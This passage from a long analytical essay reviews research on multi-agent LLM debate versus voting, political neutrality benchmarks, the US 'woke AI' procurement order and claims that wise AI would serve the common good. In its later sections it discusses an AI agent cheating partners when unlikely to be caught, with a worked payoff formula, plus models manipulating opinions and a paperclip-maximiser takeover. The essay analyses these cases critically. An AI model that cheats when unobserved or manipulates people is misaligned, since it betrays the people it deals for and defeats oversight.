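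Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change how accurate each copy is on average. In their model, a copy keeps a tally for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. Reading another copy's answer adds one to that answer's tally. Suppose a copy has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then reads five answers from copies with the same accuracy. On average three are right, which makes the expected tally 9 out of 15, still 60 per cent. If $p_t$ is the copy's probability of being right in round $t$, then

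$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{round } t-1]=p_{t-1}.$$

A single debate between copies of a model can make their answers more or less accurate, but the gains and losses cancel on average. Debate also makes the copies' mistakes less independent, so the final vote corrects fewer of them.

The proof assumes that copies count answers and ignore the arguments for them. Some of the models in MEDLEY-BENCH followed headcounts, but others followed arguments, and debate could help those models a lot if they kept their right answers. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83 per cent. Without the key, right answers often get lost. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that debating models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sometimes produced the right answer but discarded it in the vote, which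 lowered accuracy by up to 32 points. Debate was also no more accurate than having each copy correct itself alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

The largest comparison is *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which covers 23 open models, most of them small. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine responses, so the paper compares each debate with a vote over nine independent responses. In the last column, each debater also had a persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

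| Task | One response | Debate | Vote over nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate and voting were almost equally accurate, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the copies had to read each other's responses. With the same number of tokens, voting could have used many more samples.

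Some earlier results may have understated how well debate performs. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model could process, causing the model to return an empty answer. In one comparison, fixing this reduced debate's deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that a redesigned form of debate beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. They started debates with a deliberately varied set of answers and trained models to state calibrated confidence and take account of each other's confidence. If nine of ten initial answers agree, choosing a varied set discards the information that nine agreed, which helps only if the debaters can recognise a better minority answer. The method also needs extra samples and training, so a fair comparison would give voting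 the same resources.

Smaller gains are hard to interpret. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, a debate between different models scored 54.0 per cent and simple voting scored 52.5. If this was the usual 198-question version, the difference is three questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found only a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

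### One model in several roles

Personas should help if different roles make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by varying how similar the personas in a team were. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most, by 7.3 points on common-sense questions compared with debate without personas. More varied teams lost less accuracy, but still generally did worse than teams with no personas.

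The researchers suggest that similar personas add the same bias to every answer, which voting can't remove. That would fit the mathematics of averaging, but their data offer little support, because more varied personas did not make the first answers disagree more. The personas also had little to do with the questions. When Choi and colleagues used more relevant personas for medical questions, including a doctor and a psychologist, debate reached 84.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 for voting. On school maths, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, voting still did better.

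Copies of a model that start with different opinions may still soon share the same error. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each copy of a DeepSeek model was given one participant's initial answer as its starting belief. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 96 per cent of the simulated groups when the model reasoned before answering.

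The copies' agreement didn't show that their answer was right. On the familiar version of the puzzle, 84 per cent of all the simulated groups agreed on the right answer, but when Shao replaced the usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74 per cent agreed on a wrong one. The copies also didn't need to persuade each other to reach agreement. On the familiar puzzle, 91 per cent of groups agreed fully even when the copies couldn't see each other's messages, presumably because the copies reasoned in the same way.

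Errors vary more when answers come from different models. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, teams of weak and middling models sometimes beat their best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions. They didn't need to debate to do this, since across 80 teams of three models, debate averaged 88.4 per cent and a vote among the same models averaged 89.4.

### Which questions benefit?

The gain in accuracy is most convincing for problems such as Countdown, where a reasoner can try several approaches and recognise a wrong result. Another approach can help even if it is usually worse, because the reasoner can discard its wrong results. Considering a perspective also helps when the question is about that perspective, as SimToM showed for false beliefs. It probably helps with metaphors and jokes too, because they depend on how someone would interpret them.

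For estimates and factual questions, several answers are usually more accurate than one, but most of the benefit comes from averaging or voting. Giving the model roles to play adds little if it lacks the relevant fact. For example, a model that doesn't know about the second entrance to the resident's building won't learn about it by pretending to be her neighbour. Nearly all the comparisons with voting used small models, and stronger ones may be better at playing roles and judging arguments. Ferreira and colleagues saw a hint of this in their largest model, Llama 4 Scout, which scored 87 per cent on academic questions when it used debates with varied personas, compared with 83 per cent for voting.

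When the council decides how much access matters compared with café tables, there is no true value $T$, so the identity doesn't apply. Averaging people's answers may produce a fair compromise, but it can't make the answer more accurate. For the number of taxi trips, the council could average the model's forecast with one from a taxi firm and one from a survey of residents. That would probably work better than asking the model to produce all three forecasts, since the firm and the residents have information that the model lacks.

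## When does presenting many views conflict with telling the truth?

A complete list of the views people hold will include some false ones. Suppose a third of the residents share the shopkeeper's mistaken belief that the draft plan would end morning deliveries. Omitting this belief would give the council an incomplete picture of the dispute, but presenting it as a reasonable reading of the plan would mislead anyone who relied on the list.

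### What counts as a reasonable view

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. Under this definition, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues also use, a claim that the evidence contradicts still qualifies if enough people believe it.

Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. If a quarter of a country's adults believe there is one anyway, this definition puts "yes" in the set of reasonable answers to "Do vaccines cause autism?", and a model that answers only "no" has left out a view. The validity measure that Wu and Bodhwani pair with coverage doesn't solve this, because it penalizes views that nobody holds, and people do hold this one.

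Two people who agree on every fact about a vaccine can still disagree about whether it should be compulsory, if one cares more about protecting classmates and the other about a parent's right to decide. No study could settle that disagreement, so a model can present both positions without saying anything false. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions of this kind for OvertonBench and avoided ones that call for factual recall. Its scores therefore don't show how models handle popular falsehoods.

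Many political questions mix facts and values. Whether the measles vaccine is safe enough for schools to require it depends partly on how often serious side effects occur. It also depends on how rare they must be before a school may overrule a parent, which is a value judgment. A model can answer in two parts, first giving a single account of the risks and then presenting the main positions on what schools should do.

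This gets harder when a factual mistake is someone's reason for a position on values. A model could write that some parents oppose a vaccine requirement because they believe vaccines cause autism, but that large studies have found no link. That sentence is true and includes the parents' view. However, OvertonBench gives credit only if the people who hold a view feel mostly represented, and these parents may not feel represented by a sentence that contradicts them. Training a model to maximise this score on factual questions could therefore teach it to leave out the correction.

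### Answering by the evidence

One policy is to state what the evidence shows on factual questions and present several views only on questions of value. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes similar aims for Claude, which should be factually accurate on any topic and should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

The policy works best for someone like a parent who is deciding whether to vaccinate a child and asks if vaccines cause autism. Presenting two sides would suggest that the evidence is evenly divided, and if the parent then declined the vaccine, the child could catch measles.

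Instructing a model to "just present the facts" works less well when people disagree about which facts matter, because the instruction doesn't determine which ones to include. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) points out that a writer can mislead people using only true statements, by omitting key facts or choosing unrepresentative examples. For example, a model could correctly tell a council that shops' takings rose in one town after it closed a street, but leave out three towns where they fell.

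The policy also requires someone to decide which questions have factual answers. Stray's example is "Is the current war in Gaza a genocide?", which he put to a small Llama model several times in early 2025. One answer concluded that it was not, another that it might be, and a third gave arguments on both sides. The question involves disputed events, a legal definition and a judgement about intent. To apply the policy, a developer must first decide whether the evidence settles the question, which is much of what people disagree about.

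### Presenting every widely held view

Another policy is to present each major view in its strongest form and let the reader judge. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger argues that a neutral text takes no position on a disputed issue. He adds that moderate political opinions are positions too, so a writer can't become neutral by adopting them. The policy suits questions such as compulsory vaccination or car-free streets, where a reader may never have heard the other side's best argument.

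The main danger is false balance, or presenting positions as if the evidence supported them about equally when it doesn't. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* gives the example of the US Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. This kind of neutrality risks creating false equivalence and giving fringe views equal air time. Many people also believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics altogether, as a model might by refusing to answer.

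Sanger accepts that equal space isn't always fair, so a model could give a weakly supported view less room. But a reader who sees one short paragraph can't tell whether the view has few supporters or little evidence. It is clearer to state how many people hold the view and what the evidence shows. For example, the model could tell the council that a third of residents expect to lose their morning deliveries, but that the plan lets vans in until ten.

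An AI system also has to leave some views out. Stray says that hedging every mention of a round earth would waste readers' time. But he would include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believed in one, because leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round earth should be more convincing. The answer would then depend partly on who was asking, but that isn't sycophancy as long as the conclusion stays the same.

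### Seeking answers that both sides approve of

Stray proposes a third policy, which is to judge a model by whether it persuades people fairly. He rejects the idea that AI should never influence anyone's politics. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared. But this training would penalize every change of mind, including those that good evidence should cause, so the model might learn to hide information or lie.

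His test is whether people on each side of a dispute think an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides can equally share, which he calls maximum equal approval. He compares this to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that present each side in a way that satisfies its supporters, even though the sides still disagree.

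Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state this formally. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$. The answer is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The chosen answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|.$$

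Requiring the answer to be on the frontier excludes those that both sides dislike equally when a better one is available.

An obvious objection is that people can approve of something false. Here are some invented approval scores for answers to "Do vaccines cause autism?"

| Answer | People who believe in a link | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, they do | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B. Experts are divided | 0.5 | 0.5 |
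| C. No, studies have found no link | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D. Explains why parents worry, then gives the same evidence as C | 0.55 | 0.85 |

If the model can choose only from A, B and C, all three are on the frontier and the rule picks B, which is false. If D is added, B drops off the frontier because both sides prefer D to B, and the rule picks D because it has the smallest gap of the remaining answers. Here, the rule picks a true answer only if believers in a link prefer some accurate answer to a vague one.

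Stray and colleagues expect that people will often do this, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite research in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking. But they leave the question of whether equal approval promotes true beliefs to future research.

Whether both sides approve of an accurate answer probably depends on whether they trust the same sources. Residents who expect to lose their deliveries would likely approve of a correction that quotes the plan, since they can read the plan themselves. Someone who thinks health agencies are hiding the harm from vaccines has no reason to approve of an answer that relies on those agencies. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are about sources and interpretation. If so, equal approval is least reliable in the disputes where people most need an accurate answer.

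Someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that divides $n$ people into $k$ sides and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people. With 60 residents and three sides, such a group needs at least 20 people. The method ignores the quality of people's arguments, so it has the same weakness as the popularity condition in the definition of a reasonable answer. Stray also warns that an adversary could plant text in the training data to make a position look more popular than it is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* adds that people with better access to AI developers could have more influence over what counts as neutral.

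### What people on each side approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 US controversies, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took ten questions on each from Reddit, some neutral and some charged, and had five models answer them normally. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each of the two sides and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

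| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval alone isn't enough. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers. The balanced answer ranked best under the equal-approval rule on 60 per cent of the issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of an answer that argued for their own side, though for conservatives on abortion it was 26 per cent lower. Some participants objected to seeing a second side at all, including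 one who wrote that there weren't two sides on school vouchers.

The researchers describe approval as high, which overstates it. A score of 0.5 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means that they agreed. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is less than halfway from neutral to agreement.

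Another result is more worrying if approval is meant to indicate truth. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, their ratings fell by at most 2 per cent on average between an answer that argued only for their side and a balanced one. People apparently don't find an answer much less fair when it leaves out their opponents' views, so the method relies on the opponents to notice the omission. This can work if both sides rate every answer, but the study can't show what happens when one side is factually wrong, because all 20 issues were chosen as disputes about values.

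### Neutrality and plurality

A neutral answer favours no side, while a plural answer presents several views. A model that refuses to discuss gun control is neutral in this sense but presents no views. An answer that presents six views can still seem biased if it describes five warmly and one with contempt.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models that seemed more neutral covered fewer views (correlation −0.41). They compared their results with an earlier study in which people judged how far models' answers leaned towards Democrats or Republicans.

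This evidence is very weak because it comes from only seven models and 15 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The reported rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is −0.24, which means that among the 21 possible pairs of models, the more neutral model covered fewer views in 13 pairs and more views in 8. If two of those 13 pairs had gone the other way, the correlation would have been close to zero. The example of a refusal is enough to show that neutrality and plurality are different, even without this correlation.

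Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because it is subjective and bias enters through training data, algorithms and users. They still think developers should approximate it, since neutrality can be a matter of degree. That seems sensible, but developers have to say which kind of neutrality they are approximating, and their own tests show how much this choice matters.

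### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, the scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

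Anthropic was therefore using its own model to grade Claude and its competitors. It checked the grades on a subsample, where GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85 per cent of the time. However, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer had not engaged with the request. Claude and Grok also ran with their usual system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, which may have affected the ranking.

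The test measures whether a model treats opposing sides equally across its answers, not whether each answer presents several views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. A model can therefore treat a Democrat and a Republican equally well and still show each mostly one side. One-sided answers are reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay, but they don't help a reader who wants to know what others think.

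The score also doesn't measure factual accuracy, which Anthropic lists as a separate aim. If a model had to summarise the research for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two accurate answers would differ greatly in the strength of their evidence, and the model would lose marks for that difference. A better test would include some topics where the evidence is lopsided, and would score answers on whether they reflect that.

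OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks at single answers. About 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, based on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
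- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier models. Charged liberal prompts caused the most bias. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Judging the fourth fault also requires someone to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is the original problem of defining a reasonable answer.

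OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

Stray and colleagues criticise developers' tests as proprietary, opaque and limited to the US divide between liberals and conservatives. Calling the tests proprietary is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. But their study has an important advantage because it used human ratings from both sides. It found that the default answers of four of the five models still leaned liberal in 2026, with GPT 5.4 showing the largest gap, at 0.12. These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding that its newer models were less biased than its older ones, since a less biased model can still lean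 liberal. The studies also tested different versions with different methods.

### The US "truth-seeking" requirement

Developers also have a commercial reason to publish such tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

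Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is close to the policy of answering by the evidence. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

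Neither principle requires a model to present several views. Companies can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

The order's own examples are the best argument for it. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. That is a factual error, whatever one thinks of diversity. The hardest cases involve concepts that the order lists as part of DEI, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, because researchers can at least partly test claims about them. If a user asks whether employers treat identical job applications differently by race, truth-seeking requires the model to report the studies, but a company may worry that an official will see the answer as ideological.

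OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, explains how to apply the order. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Companies must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also request the results of a company's bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. If a company refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the company must pay for removing the model. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

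Agencies have since written the principles into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) included them in an acquisition letter in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, included them in a draft contract clause, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). By August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the title of the proposed clause referred to safeguarding data in language models. The agency issued a clause around the start of October, and *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported both relief and worry about how it would work. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles,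 according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objects that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies must satisfy the government's definitions of truth and neutrality to win contracts. Defenders can reply that the order covers only what the government buys and tells OMB to give companies latitude. But a company that sells one model to all its customers may change it for all of them to keep a federal contract.

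In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the memo's stated aims but thinks its enforcement is too weak. Companies evaluate their own models, complaints usually go to the company instead of the government, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also claims, too strongly, that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. Models can consult sources, and an agency can test their accuracy on questions with known answers, though the memo doesn't require anyone independent to run such a test.

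Hickok's main example is Grok. A coalition that included her organisation warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing answers that promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Such answers would be failures of truth-seeking under any reasonable reading. As of March 2026, Grok was still in wide federal use, including on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users. The government's version may behave differently from the public one, but Hickok notes that the public can't see test results that would show whether it does.

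## Would a system that understands all sides serve the common good?

Suppose a model passes every test described so far. It knows what each resident believes, presents every position fairly and gets the facts right. A property developer who wants the street closed could still use it to write each resident the letter most likely to persuade that resident. So the council also has to ask whether such a model would act for everyone's benefit.

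Johnson and colleagues think that it might. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who reason wisely are more oriented towards the common good, so perhaps wise AI would be too.
2. Giving AI the right values directly is hard, because people disagree about what those are. Some would maximise average well-being, others total well-being, and others would include the whole biosphere. Values have also changed so much in recent history that fixing today's could stall moral progress.
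3. Developers should therefore teach AI good ways of reasoning. For example, a system could refrain from any action that risks harm according to one of several conflicting human norms, and use metacognition to learn what those norms are and avoid overconfidence.
4. Institutions such as governments and markets already steer people's conflicting interests in useful directions, and could do the same for AI systems while values continue to evolve.

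The example in the third step already contains the value that harm to people matters. It also favours inaction, although leaving the street open harms the families who breathe the exhaust. Still, people may find it easier to agree on a few rules like this than on a complete set of values.

### Do wise people do more good?

In *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior*, Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) tested the first step in humans with a preregistered survey of 13,500 people in nine European countries. Participants could divide €100 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity raising money for small solar grids in places without electricity. The researchers carried out the decisions of a random 1 per cent of participants, so the choice could cost them real money. Participants also reported six other behaviours, including giving blood, voting and volunteering.

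To measure wisdom, the researchers asked some participants to recall a recent conflict and rate ten statements about how they had thought about it. Others rated fifteen statements about how they had thought about the donation, and a fifth of the sample did both. The statements covered intellectual humility, openness to change, attention to other perspectives, willingness to compromise, and stepping back from one's own viewpoint.

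Wiser people did a little more of everything on the list. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on the conflict questions gave 0.078 standard deviations more to atmosfair, and the figure for the donation questions was 0.128. For the other behaviours, effects on the conflict measure ranged from 0.05 for voting to 0.20 for following pandemic rules. The pattern appeared in all nine countries and mostly held after controlling for trust, values and other traits.

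Andor and colleagues say that wisdom contributes as much as gender, age, education and income combined. The table shows the percentage of the remaining variation that each factor explains once the others are accounted for.

| Behaviour | Wisdom (conflict) | Four social factors | Wisdom (donation) | Four social factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to atmosfair | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gave to charity last year | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
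| Amount given last year | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Gave blood | 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Followed pandemic rules | 4.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Voted | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Volunteers | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Belongs to environmental group | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Wisdom explained more of the variation in how much people gave than the social factors did in seven of the sixteen comparisons, and less in eight. It always explained less than 5 per cent, so many wise people must have given little and many unwise people a lot.

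The survey also can't show that wisdom causes giving. The researchers tried to raise wisdom by asking some participants to consider the donation as an observer would. These participants scored slightly higher on wisdom than a control group but gave no more. Andor and colleagues conclude that the link between wisdom and giving reflects a stable trait, which brief prompts may not change. But if their groups were of similar size, the prompt raised wisdom by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Even if the link were entirely causal, donations would have risen by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for this survey to detect.

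The study also measured how much people gave, not how well they judged what to give. A careful person who kept the €100 because her family needed it, or because she doubted that the solar grids would work, would count as less generous. Andor and colleagues say that wisdom is not a form of altruism. A later version of the study, *Wisdom to give*, describes wise reasoning as calibrating generosity. It reports that the link between wise reasoning and giving was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who include strangers in their sense of self. This would make sense if wise people give when they can afford to, but the analysis was exploratory, and we can't tell from a donor's income whether the gift did any good. A better test would vary how effective the charity is and check whether wiser people respond.

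### Understanding people without caring about them

Even if wisdom makes people more generous, the reason may be something that machines lack. Most people feel guilty when they hurt someone, so a person who sees that the closure would trap a neighbour at home has a reason to object. A system without that concern could understand the neighbour's situation equally well and do nothing. Johnson and colleagues note that most models of wisdom treat concern for others as a component separate from metacognition. If that concern explains the generosity, a system built with only metacognition would lack what makes people generous.

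The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In his best-known illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them and kills everyone in its way. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that wise AI would probably be indifferent to people. But it does mean that anyone who expects wise AI to be kind needs a reason beyond its intelligence.

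The six perspectival strategies don't clearly give a system a commitment to the common good, because a con artist can use nearly all of them. He is aware of what he doesn't know about his victim, plans for several ways the conversation could go, and defers to an accomplice who knows the family. Only viewpoint balancing, which involves integrating different people's interests, seems to demand more. If integrating interests means finding a plan that others will accept, con artists do that too. If it means giving other people's interests weight in the decision, then a company that trains a model to do it is also teaching the model a value.

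*A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) raises a similar problem about human wisdom. It responds to an account by Grossmann and colleagues that bases wisdom on moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition without settling how the two are related. Lees and Young point out that if they are independent, people with plenty of metacognition and few moral aspirations would be Machiavellian manipulators.

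Lees and Young mainly criticise the account for leaving out theory of mind, since it defined perspectival metacognition as reflection on one's own thinking. In the account's example, someone must catch a train to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding, and can get a ticket only by stealing one from a rich-looking passenger. An unwise person would apply the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wise person would also consider loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young ask how the wise person could realise that loyalty matters here without imagining how the friend would feel.

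If theory of mind is part of wisdom, wise people should be more accurate about what others think and feel. In 2020, Lees and Young knew of no study that had tested this. Accuracy matters because a humble reasoner can consider several perspectives and still get them wrong, as people often did in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues include theory of mind in their account of cooperation, as something metacognition has to manage. But including it doesn't resolve the worry about manipulators, who also need to know what their victims think.

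Lees and Young also cite a 2017 experiment in which prompting people to reason this way made them cooperate more. That is better causal evidence than the survey. Andor and colleagues caution that the study's participants were college students and convenience samples of Americans.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Language models can already change people's political opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reviews research on this and identifies three dangers. A widely used model could shift political support towards one side, move opinions in ways unconnected to the truth, or undermine people's ability to form their own views by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning.

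The same ability can help people. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A model that can work out why someone believes a rumour about the street closure can use that knowledge either to correct the rumour or to make a new one more convincing.

A model's instructions seem to make a large difference to how much it changes people's opinions. In one experiment, models acted as discussion partners, and opinions moved less than in earlier studies where researchers told models to persuade. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only rough evidence, but it fits the objection that a system's understanding of people doesn't determine how it will use that understanding.

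### Would reputation and institutions keep a selfish system honest?

Johnson and colleagues suggest that even a selfish agent may do best by serving the common good, if it deals with the same partners repeatedly or if others hear how it behaves. A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose an AI purchasing agent gains 3 from each honest deal, 5 from a deal in which it cheats, and 1 from every later deal once its partner has noticed. Let $\delta$ be the chance that another deal follows each one, and $q$ the chance that the partner notices a cheat. Staying honest is at least as good as cheating once if

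$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\delta\,\frac{q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 3}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If the partner always notices cheating, honesty is the better strategy whenever there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another deal. If the partner notices one cheat in four, the chance has to be at least 80 per cent. If the partner never notices, cheating is always the better strategy. A system that understands people very well may be better at cheating unnoticed, so the ability that is supposed to make it cooperative could weaken its reason to cooperate. A very powerful system might also lose little when a partner stops trusting it.

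Reputation also discourages selfishness more than it encourages generosity. *It pays to be nice but not really nice*, a study across seven countries, describes research in which people judged others more harshly the more selfishly they acted, but thought hardly any better of them for being especially selfless. Concern for reputation might therefore stop a system from cheating residents without giving it a reason to do more than they expect. Johnson and colleagues add that shame and guilt also make people's promises credible, and humans and AI may not share these emotions.

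They also reply that institutions can channel an agent's behaviour, whatever its motives. Courts and regulators do this for companies, but they have to find out what happened and hold someone responsible, which will be harder if an AI system acts faster than officials can check. Institutions can also reward the wrong thing. If the council judged its model by how many residents withdrew their objections, it would reward the model for wearing people down.

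Johnson and colleagues accept that AI wisdom might differ sharply from human wisdom, because human metacognition evolved largely to save scarce mental effort and AI has far more computing power. They also concede that trying to build wise AI would be riskier than halting AI progress altogether, but they consider it clearly preferable to making systems ever more capable without wisdom. Their preference is plausible for intellectual humility, which should make a system more open to correction. The case is less clear for skills that help a system predict and influence people, since these would make a system with bad goals more dangerous.

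They also expect AI to remain a tool for people in the medium term. If so, its effect on the common good depends heavily on who uses it and for what.

### The Habermas Machine

One promising use is helping people who disagree talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built an assistant that suggested ways to reword messages in heated online conversations about politics. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed.

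The Habermas Machine has a more ambitious aim, which is to write a statement that a whole group can endorse. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that free and rational discussion could lead people to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each round followed the same steps:

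- Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
- One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice vote using those predictions selects the best.
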